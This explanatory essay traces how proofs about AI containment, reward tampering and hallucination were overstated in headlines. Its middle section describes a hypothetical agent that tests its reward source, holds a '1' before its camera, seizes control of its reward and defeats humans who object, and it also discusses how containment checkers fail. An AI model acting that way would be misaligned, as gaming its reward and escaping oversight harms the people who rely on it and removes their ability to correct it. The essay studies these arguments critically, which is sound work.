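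Undecidability also requires programs that can run without a time limit. With a limit, a checker can simulate the program until time runs out, although Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must sometimes take nearly as long as the limit. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) notes that an ordinary neural network always halts, so one could in principle test it on every possible input. The test would take far too long in practice, because even an input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, has roughly 10³⁰ possible values, but the problem is still decidable.

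Melo and colleagues prefer to check each output as the network produces it and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This works for any system that is guaranteed to halt. They concede that the main difficulty is writing the rule that judges the outputs. Alfonseca's Harm function has the same problem, which Alfonseca sets aside in the 2021 proof by treating harm as a single labelled operation.

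### From the theorem to the headline

| Text | Claim | Change from the previous text |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No single algorithm can decide harmfulness for every program and input | none |
| Abstract, 2021 | "Total containment is, in principle, impossible" | turns a limit on prediction into a limit on containment |
| Title | Superintelligence cannot be contained | drops "total" and "in principle" |
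| Press release, January 2021 | "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines" | replaces algorithms with people and "contain" with "control" |
| ScienceAlert story | Could we control a superintelligence? "Almost definitely not" | adds a probability that nobody calculated |

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues themselves made the biggest change, from "no perfect harm checker" to "cannot be contained", years before the press release. Their 2016 preprint had the same proof and the same title, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*.

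"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" became more careful before its journal publication. The 2016 abstract calls "such containment" impossible, and the 2021 version changes this to "total containment". The later version also explains that Turing's theorem doesn't make every program unpredictable, and that, at best, we would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Few readers of the title would guess that a checker that made one mistake in a trillion programs would be consistent with that statement.

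The claim about the simulations needed for strict containment became stronger, from "theoretically (and practically) infeasible" in 2016 to "theoretically (and practically) impossible" in 2021. The theorem doesn't support "practically" in either version.

The press release came from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Cebrian and his co-author Iyad Rahwan worked. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Computer Scientists* (2021), dated 11 January, twice says the research shows that controlling a superintelligent AI would be impossible, once with the word "fundamentally". The correct quantifier appears only in the eighth of nine paragraphs, which explains that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm. Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* has the same text, with a subtitle that at least attributes the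 limitation to algorithms.

The word "control" widens the formalization gap. In the paper, Control is a function that runs or blocks a program depending on the output of Harm. Most readers who see the word in a headline will take it to include laws, off switches and careful training, none of which the proof covers.

The release quotes Rahwan as saying that a containment algorithm might "inadvertently halt its own operations", leaving people unsure whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. He says this makes the algorithm "unusable". The quotation is confusing because the usual problem with a checker that simulates the AI is that it may never stop. Even so, engineers could keep the AI blocked until the checker approved it. Some harmless programs would then wait forever, so the checker would fail the paper's definition of containment, but it would still be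 usable.

### The news, and the news again

The preprint had already led to a similar news story in 2016, when the technology site Motherboard reported that it would be impossible to contain an AI once it became superintelligent. IMDEA Networks (2016), another author's institute in Madrid, reposted the story that August. But Motherboard also warned that this was "all theory", and that we might be able to make an algorithm behave properly even if no other algorithm could predict it. The press release more than four years later had no such caveat.

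Coverage of the 2021 release varied. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) kept "algorithms" in its headline and used "argue" for the scientists' claim in its first sentence. IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a second institutional release, had a milder headline but repeated "fundamentally impossible" in the text.

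When Synced contacted Alfonseca for *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), he replied by email that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all." This restored the missing quantifier, but the article's full headline still ends "New Study Says 'No'".

ScienceAlert correctly explained that we can tell whether some specific programs halt but have no method for every program. It also gave a different reason for the conclusion, that we can't simulate a machine we can't comprehend. The proof has nothing to do with comprehension. Anyone can understand the Goldbach program, which is only a few lines long, and still not know whether it is safe.

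The same substitution happened to a second claim in the paper, that "we may not even know" when superintelligent machines have arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues base this on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no single program can decide whether any given program has a particular property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. ScienceAlert instead gave the machine's "incomprehensibility" as the reason. Neither reason shows that we would fail to notice a particular superintelligence. No general procedure can read arbitrary code and determine whether it plays perfect noughts and crosses, but we can check a particular player by going through every possible game.

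ScienceAlert has reissued the story at least twice, and each time the headline changed:

- In January 2021, as Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) records, it was "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI".
- By September 2022, according to Mind Matters (2022), "Calculations Show" had become "Researchers Say".
- In June 2023 it became Nield (2023), in *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*.

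The headline should have stated what the calculations show instead of using the more modest "suggest". The 2023 version also mentions ChatGPT and says it was updated to reflect advances in AI, although the proof had not changed since 2016.

The AI-generated summary of *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, attributes the warning to "multiple studies".

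Old theorems can also be reported as news. In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published a Russian-language article, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). It credits a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, the journal in which Rice published his theorem in 1953. The article correctly explains that no program can guarantee the behaviour of arbitrary code, but then infers that nobody can prove that an AI will always behave safely. This does not follow, because a method that fails for some programs could still work for some AIs.

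A month earlier, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence") had used the same mathematics to argue that an all-powerful digital mind is impossible. The halting problem means that no AI can answer every question about programs, but people can't either, and an AI could be far more capable than people without doing so. People have therefore drawn opposing slogans from the same theorem, that AI is too powerful to control and that it will never be very powerful.

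### The authors' reasons and the objections

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers can prove things about particular programs. This is called *formal verification*, and it has helped make train scheduling safer. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input. They believe the problems we would want a superintelligence to work on, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, rule out such restrictions. They object to isolation for a similar reason, since a machine that can't communicate with anyone is of little use. They add that even a machine limited to answering questions might manipulate the people who talk to it.

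These concerns are reasonable, but they are about usefulness and human weakness, and none follows from the theorem. At most, they show that we may face a trade-off between how much a machine can do and how sure we can be that it is safe.

The paper's other illustration is the *busy beaver*, a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody had settled the case of machines with five states. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that a superintelligence must be even harder to analyse. But they point out that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from solving the problem for a given size. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, solved the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

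CSER objected that we care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also denied that being able to simulate any program makes an AI as unpredictable as any program. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, and we hardly call people unpredictable in principle. Engineers could also build an AI that never runs arbitrary subprograms.

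That last suggestion has become harder to follow because companies now sell AI agents that write and run their own code. Pérez-Acle's checker is meant for this situation. It would let the agent write any program but run only those the checker could clear.

CSER accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a great potential source of risk. But its response also overstates the paper by saying Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "AI safety is impossible" for superintelligent systems, when their abstract rules out only *total* containment.

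### No proof that it can, or proof that it can't

In February 2024 the publisher Taylor & Francis promoted a book by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, with a press release headed *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. The headline means that Yampolskiy searched the literature and found no such proof, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim that somebody has proved AI uncontrollable.

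Yampolskiy's main recommendation is that developers should have to show that AI is controllable before they build it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, and a reader can accept it without believing, or having proof, that control is impossible.

But the misreading comes close to what Yampolskiy believes. The release later quotes him saying that people can't permanently control a superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist." A failure to find a proof of safety can't establish that no such design is possible. The release also quotes him saying that we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts, even if we never reach 100%. Newsweek repeated all these claims without separating the survey's findings from Yampolskiy's conclusions.

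Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went further in a *Scientific American* opinion piece, "AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence". Hunt wrote that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem, and cited a 2022 paper by Yampolskiy. But near the end of the piece, Yampolskiy tells Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which is inconsistent with knowing that there is no solution.

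### What the surveys repeat

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list dozens of results in a table with a column for whether each one is proven. Several entries carry a qualification, such as "under strict assumptions", but "Uncontainability", the table's name for Alfonseca's result, is marked only "Y". The table therefore repeats the claim in the title of Alfonseca's paper.

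Their text is closer to the theorem. It describes uncontainability as the inability to prevent a superintelligence from harming people "by recognizing the intent ahead of time". This correctly limits the result to prediction, but it omits that the proof rules out only a method that works for every program. It also adds "intent", which the proof never mentions and its program HaltHarm doesn't have. The best short version is in the survey's abstract, which concludes that results of this kind "deny 100%-guarantees for security".

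The survey describes Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable much more carefully. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof covers only *explicit* control, in which a machine follows orders literally, and only under "degenerate conditions" involving self-referential paradoxes. For example, nothing can carry out the order "disobey this order." They add that, by the same proof, nobody can have perfect explicit control over another human or even over themselves. These qualifications, which Yampolskiy had co-written three years earlier, would have helped readers of the 2024 press release about him.

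In the abstract of a philosophical review, Haider first argues that *complete* control is unattainable, defining it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Two sentences later, Haider drops the qualification and writes that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the halting problem and other theories "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment".

Pérez-Acle's paper on the same subject has a more accurate title, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Readers can tell from the word "every" that a rulebook might still certify many safe programs. Pérez-Acle credits the reduction from halting to harm to Alfonseca and colleagues. The introduction also lists claims the paper does not make, such as that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless.

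## Reward tampering: from numbered assumptions to a news headline by way of Twitter

In 2022 several news sites reported that a Google DeepMind researcher had said in a co-written paper that AI would wipe out humanity. Unlike the containment headlines, which traced back to a theorem, these reports came from an argument with six numbered assumptions, several of which contain the word "likely" or "probably".

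Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford wrote "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" with Marcus Hutter, who held posts at DeepMind and the Australian National University. The paper appeared in AI Magazine. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent that has to work out from experience where its reward comes from, whereas the theorems about optimal policies take the reward for each state as given.

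### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter explain the idea for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by supposing either that reward matches the number on the box or that it matches the number the camera reads.

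Suppose the agent starts 99% sure of the box explanation. As long as nothing blocks the camera's view, both explanations predict every reward equally well, so experience never changes those odds. Then the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4, and receives a reward of 1. The box explanation predicted 0.4, so the agent drops it and becomes certain of the camera explanation. This part of the argument is as solid as a proof because it uses only the definitions of the two explanations and the standard rule for updating probabilities.

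Whether the agent should run the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by doing what we want, and running the test means giving up one step's reward. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can afterwards collect 1 per step, a gain of 0.4. At 1% confidence in that explanation, the expected gain is 0.004 per step, so the test is worthwhile if the agent plans more than 150 steps ahead. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead should leave the camera alone.

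The rest of the argument is informal. According to The Conversation article, the agent will never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce those risks a little further, so the agent competes with us for all the energy on Earth and wins.

### Six assumptions and their odds

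Cohen later wrote an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, for a prize contest on the risk of AI catastrophe. It estimates how likely each of the assumptions is to fail for at least a given share of very advanced agents, if their makers do nothing special to avoid the problem. Cohen deliberately made these estimates lean towards human survival.

| Assumption, in plain words | Cohen's odds that it fails | Agents that might escape it |
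|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | 10%, for at least 5% of agents | none that Cohen accepts |
| 2. It probably weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on the answer | 40%, for at least 40% | agents that stay close to imitating people |
| 3. It probably has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation | 25%, for at least 35% | agents that have only ever seen a chessboard |
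| 4. A test between the explanations is cheap | 30%, for at least 30% | agents that plan only a short way ahead |
| 5. If we can't conceivably find a theoretical reason why a feat is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | 15%, for at least 10% | agents sealed in a room with their operator |
| 6. It can probably beat a weaker player at any game it is possible to win | 5%, for at least 1% | none |

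Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and believes the result. The last two imply that it can seize control of its reward and defeat anyone who objects, which makes its cheating catastrophic.

Assumption 5 says that something is probably possible if no proof of its impossibility is conceivable. This resembles the mistake of reading "not proved possible" as "proved impossible", but in the opposite direction. Stating it openly as an assumption is fair, and a reader can reject it.

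The Conversation article concedes that this "may start to feel like a lot of assumptions" and asks readers to note how plausible each one is. But assumptions that are each plausible can still be unlikely to all be true. If each of the six had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all six being true would be only 53%. They probably aren't independent, since a very capable agent is more likely to satisfy several at once, so the real figure could well be higher, though no theorem settles what it is.

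The essay is bolder than the paper in one respect, its omission of the word "likely". The paper, as quoted in Futurism's *We're Doomed*, concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent "would likely intervene in the provision of goal-information, with catastrophic consequences". In the essay, Cohen, the paper's lead author, writes that it follows from the six assumptions that such an agent "would cause everyone to die".

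The essay's title is also easy to misread. Cohen gets the 35% by adding up ways to survive: 48% that governments or smaller groups stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI, 3% that practically nobody is careless, and 10% that every carelessly built agent happens to break at least one assumption. These total 61%, leaving a 39% chance of catastrophe. The journal's reviewers assessed the argument but not these odds, and most of the 61% comes from guesses about politics, such as a 90% chance that the European Union passes a suitable law. The total also depends on how much a reader trusts the assumptions. Replacing the 10% with 50% would bring it to 101%, and the sum would no longer put any lower limit on the risk.

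### Objections to the assumptions

The most disputed point is whether such an agent would try to get reward at all. Turner and others argued that a system trained with reward may end up with a different goal, an objection already raised against the power-seeking theorems.

Cohen replied with the example of an agent that is repeatedly put into new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence of success, experiment to find out what produces it, and then do more of that. An agent that has learned this strategy will at least consider it elsewhere and, Cohen argues, find that it works there too. In the essay, Cohen asks readers to conclude "that's that then" rather than that there are good arguments on both sides.

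That inference seems hasty. A commenter under the essay pointed out that a monk can work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse them, because taking them would change what the monk cares about. The video-game case shows that a capable agent must be able to find out where reward comes from, but not that it will want reward more than anything else it has learned to want. Cohen answered that an agent which pursues success, and judges success by reward, is optimising reward whatever its deeper motive. This is true of an agent that behaves that way in every setting, but the objectors doubt that training produces such an agent.

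Cohen also conceded in that discussion, with regret, that the wording of Assumption 1 did not make clear that the agent must investigate the origin of its reward. A reader going through the six assumptions could therefore accept the first without noticing its most controversial part.

Another gap turned up in Assumption 4. Some agents stop receiving reward after a while and know it, so they can't test anything. Cohen admits that this "suggests that there is a missing assumption", namely that a test is possible, but defends the paper "on a technicality", because we can treat an impossible test as infinitely expensive. The case matters for safety because an agent that can't decide between the two explanations should try to satisfy both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote great resources to protecting it, but it would also devote vast resources to improving the number on the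 box, which means improving the world.

The chessboard exception to Assumption 3 is another concession. For an agent that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving computers and memory cells. Cohen answers that useful work mostly happens in the real world, and predicts that developers will probably give advanced agents ready-made models of it, which may or may not happen.

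Hutter had also co-written an earlier paper with a more hopeful title, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). It is about whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. Cohen considers the paper's solution to tampering with a reward function's inputs unworkable in general, because it requires the designers to give the agent a perfect model of its environment.

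### From "likely" to "will"

The title "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" is a generic sentence with no "likely", and only the word "advanced" hints at the paper's assumptions. It is also much less alarming than the paper's conclusion, since few readers would guess that this intervention involves killing everyone.

The University of Oxford's announcement, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, uses "could" in its title, and its text states three times that the claims are "subject to" a number of assumptions. It never lists the six assumptions, and it refers readers to social media for more technical detail.

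Cohen had posted a thread about the paper on Twitter. Its most quoted sentence begins "Under the conditions we have identified" and ends by calling an existential catastrophe "not just possible, but likely". This is a fair summary of the paper's conclusion, but it doesn't name any of the conditions, and people quoting it can easily leave out the opening clause that mentions them.

BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity* quotes the whole sentence in its text, but its headline omits the condition in the first six words. IFLScience's headline, *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe*, continues with "not just possible but likely" and also omits the condition. Futurism used "We're Doomed" in its headline, but included "If these assumptions hold true" near the end of the story.

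Motherboard, the Vice site that had covered the containment preprint in 2016, ran the strongest headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, which Slashdot copied word for word. It changed "likely" to "will" and "sufficiently advanced agent" to "AI". The story's opening sentence restores "likely" and "superintelligent". The passage that Slashdot reposted then describes the most successful AI models as generative adversarial networks, in which one part of a program makes pictures or sentences and another part grades them. The paper is about reinforcement learning agents, so a reader would be misled about the kind of AI it covers as well as how certain its conclusion is.

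| Text | Claim | What remains of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's title | Advanced agents intervene in the provision of reward | "advanced" |
| Oxford's announcement | Future AI "could" be a serious danger | "several assumptions", in the text |
| The Conversation | An advanced agent would "likely" be incompatible with human survival | all six, in everyday words, further down |
| Cohen's thread | Catastrophe is "not just possible, but likely" | "the conditions we have identified" |
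| BroBible's headline | AI will "likely" eliminate humanity | none |
| Motherboard's headline | AI will eliminate humanity | none |

The article in The Conversation shows that a short, readable version can keep all the assumptions. It says the agent should test both explanations if it is rational, has no strong innate convictions and would risk little reward by testing. It later adds the assumptions that an agent can gain enough power and that it would beat humans in a contest. However, its opening states the conclusion without any of these conditions.

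The correction that followed concerned DeepMind's name in the headline, not the headline's account of the result. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that the company asked Motherboard to remove its name. DeepMind claimed that the paper listed Hutter's DeepMind affiliation in "error", and that he had contributed only as a university professor. It declined to comment on whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard replied that it changes a headline only for a factual error, and Hutter's own website called him a senior researcher at DeepMind.

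So the argument was about the words "Google Deepmind Researcher", which were accurate. Nobody in Vice's account challenged "Will Eliminate Humanity", which misstates the paper's conclusion. In the headline of its follow-up story, Motherboard attributed to the paper the claim that AI "could end humanity", in effect correcting the verb without saying so.

### The claim in later work

Cohen's biography at the AI safety organisation LawZero (*Michael Cohen*) summarises the result in one sentence. That sentence includes "subject to several assumptions" and "would likely", and limits the claim to algorithms that "explicitly plan over the long term using a learned model of the world". It is more accurate than any of the headlines and shorter than most of the stories' opening paragraphs.

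The claim also appeared in the journal Science in 2024. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, argues that an advanced system which aims to maximise its reward, and from which people at some point withhold reward, has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop "if it has the opportunity". The abstract omits the numbered assumptions. It narrows the claim to "long-term planning agents" and describes an incentive, which is weaker than a prediction of what they will do. A blog post on the article, *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), quotes its statement that a sufficiently capable agent "could take control of its rewards".

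Bengio and colleagues' policy proposal is stronger than the claim, since they want to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. To justify this ban, the six assumptions need only be likely enough to make the risk unacceptable. Cohen co-wrote the Science article, so its careful wording is weak evidence of how researchers with no stake in the argument would cite it.

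### Experiments on passing a message along

Psychologists have long studied retelling by passing a message along a chain of people. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on down the chain.

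The researchers divided the conversations into 61 possible units of information and tracked each one. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 units, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People further down the chain also added seven units, two of which survived to the end.

After the first two positions, where losses were heavier, a unit of information of any kind had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. If Cohen's six assumptions disappeared independently at that rate, all six would survive one retelling 26% of the time and three retellings less than 2% of the time.

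As the message was retold, its alarming tone lasted better than its details. Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, so the negative share of the message grew. Listeners tended to shift their opinion towards the message they heard (a correlation of 0.55). Speakers who considered triclosan riskier tended to pass on a more negative message, though this correlation was weak (0.25). In computer simulations based on these results, the message drifted towards what the group already believed, so a group that wasn't worried would make it more reassuring. The experiment therefore doesn't show that retelling always makes a message scarier.

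Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the effect of retelling from the effect of shortening. They paid online workers to cut 16 abstracts from the New England Journal of Medicine, each about 2,000 characters long, to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and 64. Each abstract went through eight chains of workers, and each worker after the first saw only the previous worker's summary. For comparison, other workers summarised the original abstract directly at each length.

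At the same length, summaries from the chains stated the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries. Accuracy fell more for the conclusion than for any other part, including minor details about the participants. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die, but that the association reversed after the researchers took smoking and other factors into account. As the summaries in one chain got shorter, this qualification became less clear, and the last summary contradicted the study.

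The longer a key word had lasted in a chain of summaries, the more likely it was to survive the next step, while facts became less likely to survive. A summary can therefore keep a study's vocabulary but lose its findings. Summaries that stuck closely to the original's key terms lost less in later steps. When a chain passed through a very good summary, the next version was usually about as accurate as one written directly from the original, or better, except on the conclusion.

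Both experiments used lay participants, and neither involved a theorem or a numbered list of assumptions. People on social media can also share a post unchanged, so a link with a bad headline may add no new error and still bring the headline to many more readers, as Slashdot's link did.

The coverage of Cohen's paper resembles Moussaïd's pattern in that the details disappeared and the alarm survived, but the chain was short. BroBible had Cohen's full sentence, Futurism had the paper's conclusion, and Motherboard interviewed Cohen. The conditions disappeared in a single step, between a source the writer had read and the headline above the story. That looks more like shortening than like a message garbled over many retellings.

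Length alone can't explain why Motherboard's headline left out the assumptions. The headline has 77 characters, and the first 50 are about who wrote the paper. A version that mentions the assumptions, "Paper: advanced AI would likely wipe us out, if six assumptions hold", has 68.

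## Hallucination: how a bound on base models was reported as inevitability

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as a made-up court case or a wrong birthday. In September 2025, three researchers from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech published a proof about how often this happens in *base models*, which have had their first training on text but no further training as assistants. In a post about the work, OpenAI listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception. Thirteen days later, Computerworld reported that OpenAI had admitted they were "mathematically inevitable".

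Two earlier papers probably made that headline easier to believe, since their titles also sound like proofs of inevitability.

### A truth built to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as any program that takes a string of text and always returns another string. It assumes a *ground truth function*, f, that gives the only correct answer to every string. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one string differently from f.

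Their proof resembles the program Contrary in Turing's argument. We number the possible questions and the stages of the model's training. We then build f so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from the model's answer at stage 1, the correct answer to question 2 differs from its answer at stage 2, and so on. The model therefore gets at least one question wrong at every stage. A slightly longer version of the proof builds an f for which the model gets infinitely many questions wrong at every stage.

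If question 7 is "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Paris" at stage 7, then some other answer is correct under f. The theorem therefore shows that for every model there is some possible truth that it gets wrong, but that truth may differ from model to model. Because f is computable, some other program answers every question correctly under f, and that program counts as a language model under the paper's own definition.

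In the abstract, Xu and colleagues go further, reasoning that because the formal world is part of the real world, hallucinations are "also inevitable for real world LLMs" (large language models). But the real world has only one set of facts, and the proof doesn't show that any particular model is wrong about them.

The case for inevitability is stronger for questions that take too long to compute. For example, a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ strings of length n, so no model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n can list them all once n is large. This limits what a model can answer, but the model could still decline to try.

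Xu and colleagues accept this later in the paper, where they write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. This fits badly with their formal definition, under which "I don't know" is wrong whenever f gives a different answer. They also state that their main theorem does not apply to models that get information about f from an outside source, such as a database, but neither exception is in the abstract.

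Surveys have repeated the stronger version. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls hallucination "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability", although it also mentions the formal world and recommends external aids.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) responded in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* by proving that the probability of a hallucination can be brought as close to zero as we like, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

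This is consistent with the theorem about infinitely many errors. Suppose a model is right about every question of up to a million characters and wrong about every longer one. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but people might never ask it any of those. We can infer little about how often a model errs from the number of questions it would get wrong unless we also know which questions people ask.

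Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the kind of limit this impossibility proof establishes. That seems right, but their own result is also easy to oversell. The theorem requires enough training data, which could be far more than anybody can collect, so it doesn't guarantee a reliable chatbot. Their title at least says both that hallucinations are inevitable and that they can be made statistically negligible.

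They wrote partly in response to how others had used the earlier theorem. They note that Wikipedia cites such results as a fundamental limitation, and that a journalist used them to support the claim that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

### Facts that appear only once

The title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) includes the paper's main assumption, that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

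Their example is a sentence about someone named Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that imitates text well will write them too. But no rule determines who ate what, and nearly all made-up sentences of this kind would be false.

To estimate how often the model will do this, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and five of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 5%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear only once estimates how much of future text will concern facts the model has never seen. They prove that a model's hallucination rate is at least this share minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. They assume that the training data contain no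 errors and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

In the introduction, they write that the result should "*not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because later training can reduce hallucination at the cost of calibration. The abstract adds that the argument gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data.

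The title is accurate, but the technical meaning of "calibrated" differs from the everyday one. Outside statistics the word sounds like praise, as in a well-calibrated instrument, so a reader could take the title to mean that even the best models must hallucinate. Specialists can also get the paper's assumptions wrong. Suzuki and colleagues summarise it as showing that hallucinations are inevitable when the training data and the real world have different distributions. But Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are drawn from the real distribution, and they explicitly reject "inevitable".

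Working in the same mathematical setting, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that bad calibration alone isn't enough to keep a model from hallucinating. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model produces a statement that wasn't in its training data. A model that never innovates never hallucinates, but one that does innovate will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more training data alone can't stop a model that innovates from hallucinating.

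The reason is that true statements are rare in this setting, and the model cannot tell an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. That assumption is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but it leaves out anything a model could work out, such as a sum it has never seen. The setting also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data can contain it. Das and Srivastava point out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia. "AI can't innovate without hallucinating" would be a catchy slogan for their theorem, but it would use both "innovate" and "hallucinating" in the wrong sense.

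In other settings, a program can make new statements without errors. Das and Srivastava describe a 2024 proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a program shown only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, though it may have to give up variety.

### The 2025 bound

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the earlier work to questions and to replies such as "I don't know". They start from the idea that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Their basic result, before they add questions, is

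err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **V** and **E** are the valid texts and the errors. Together they make up all the plausible texts, and |V| and |E| are how many there are of each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- **err** is the probability that the base model produces an error.
- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked at random. We count the model as judging a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
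- **δ** measures miscalibration. We take all the texts that the model judges valid, and compare how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training distribution. The difference is δ.

The theorem holds for any base model, provided that the training distribution contains no errors and the number of plausible texts is finite.

Suppose we ask a model for one person's birthday. It can reply with any of 365 dates or with "I don't know". In the training distribution, 90% of replies give the correct date and 10% are "I don't know". Two replies are therefore valid and 364 are errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005.

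| Model | Actual error rate | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date and replies exactly as the training distribution does | 0 | 0 | 0 | below zero |
| Says "I don't know" 10% of the time and otherwise picks a date at random | 0.898 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.895 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | below zero |

The model that always says "I don't know" gives the correct date a probability of zero, so it classifies that date as invalid. The correct date makes up 90% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.45. The model says "I don't know" 100% of the time, compared with 10% in the training distribution, so δ is 0.9. The bound is then 0.9 − 0.005 − 0.9, or −0.005. Error rates can't be negative, so the bound doesn't constrain this model, which never makes an error.

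The guessing model also has an err_iiv of 0.45, because it spreads its guesses over so many dates that the correct one's probability falls just below the cut-off. But it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training distribution does, so its δ is zero and the bound is barely weakened.

The two models differ only in δ. If we drop the last two terms and say that the error rate is at least twice err_iiv, we get a minimum of 90% for both models. That is almost exactly right for the guesser but clearly wrong for the other model, which never names a date and so never gives a wrong one.

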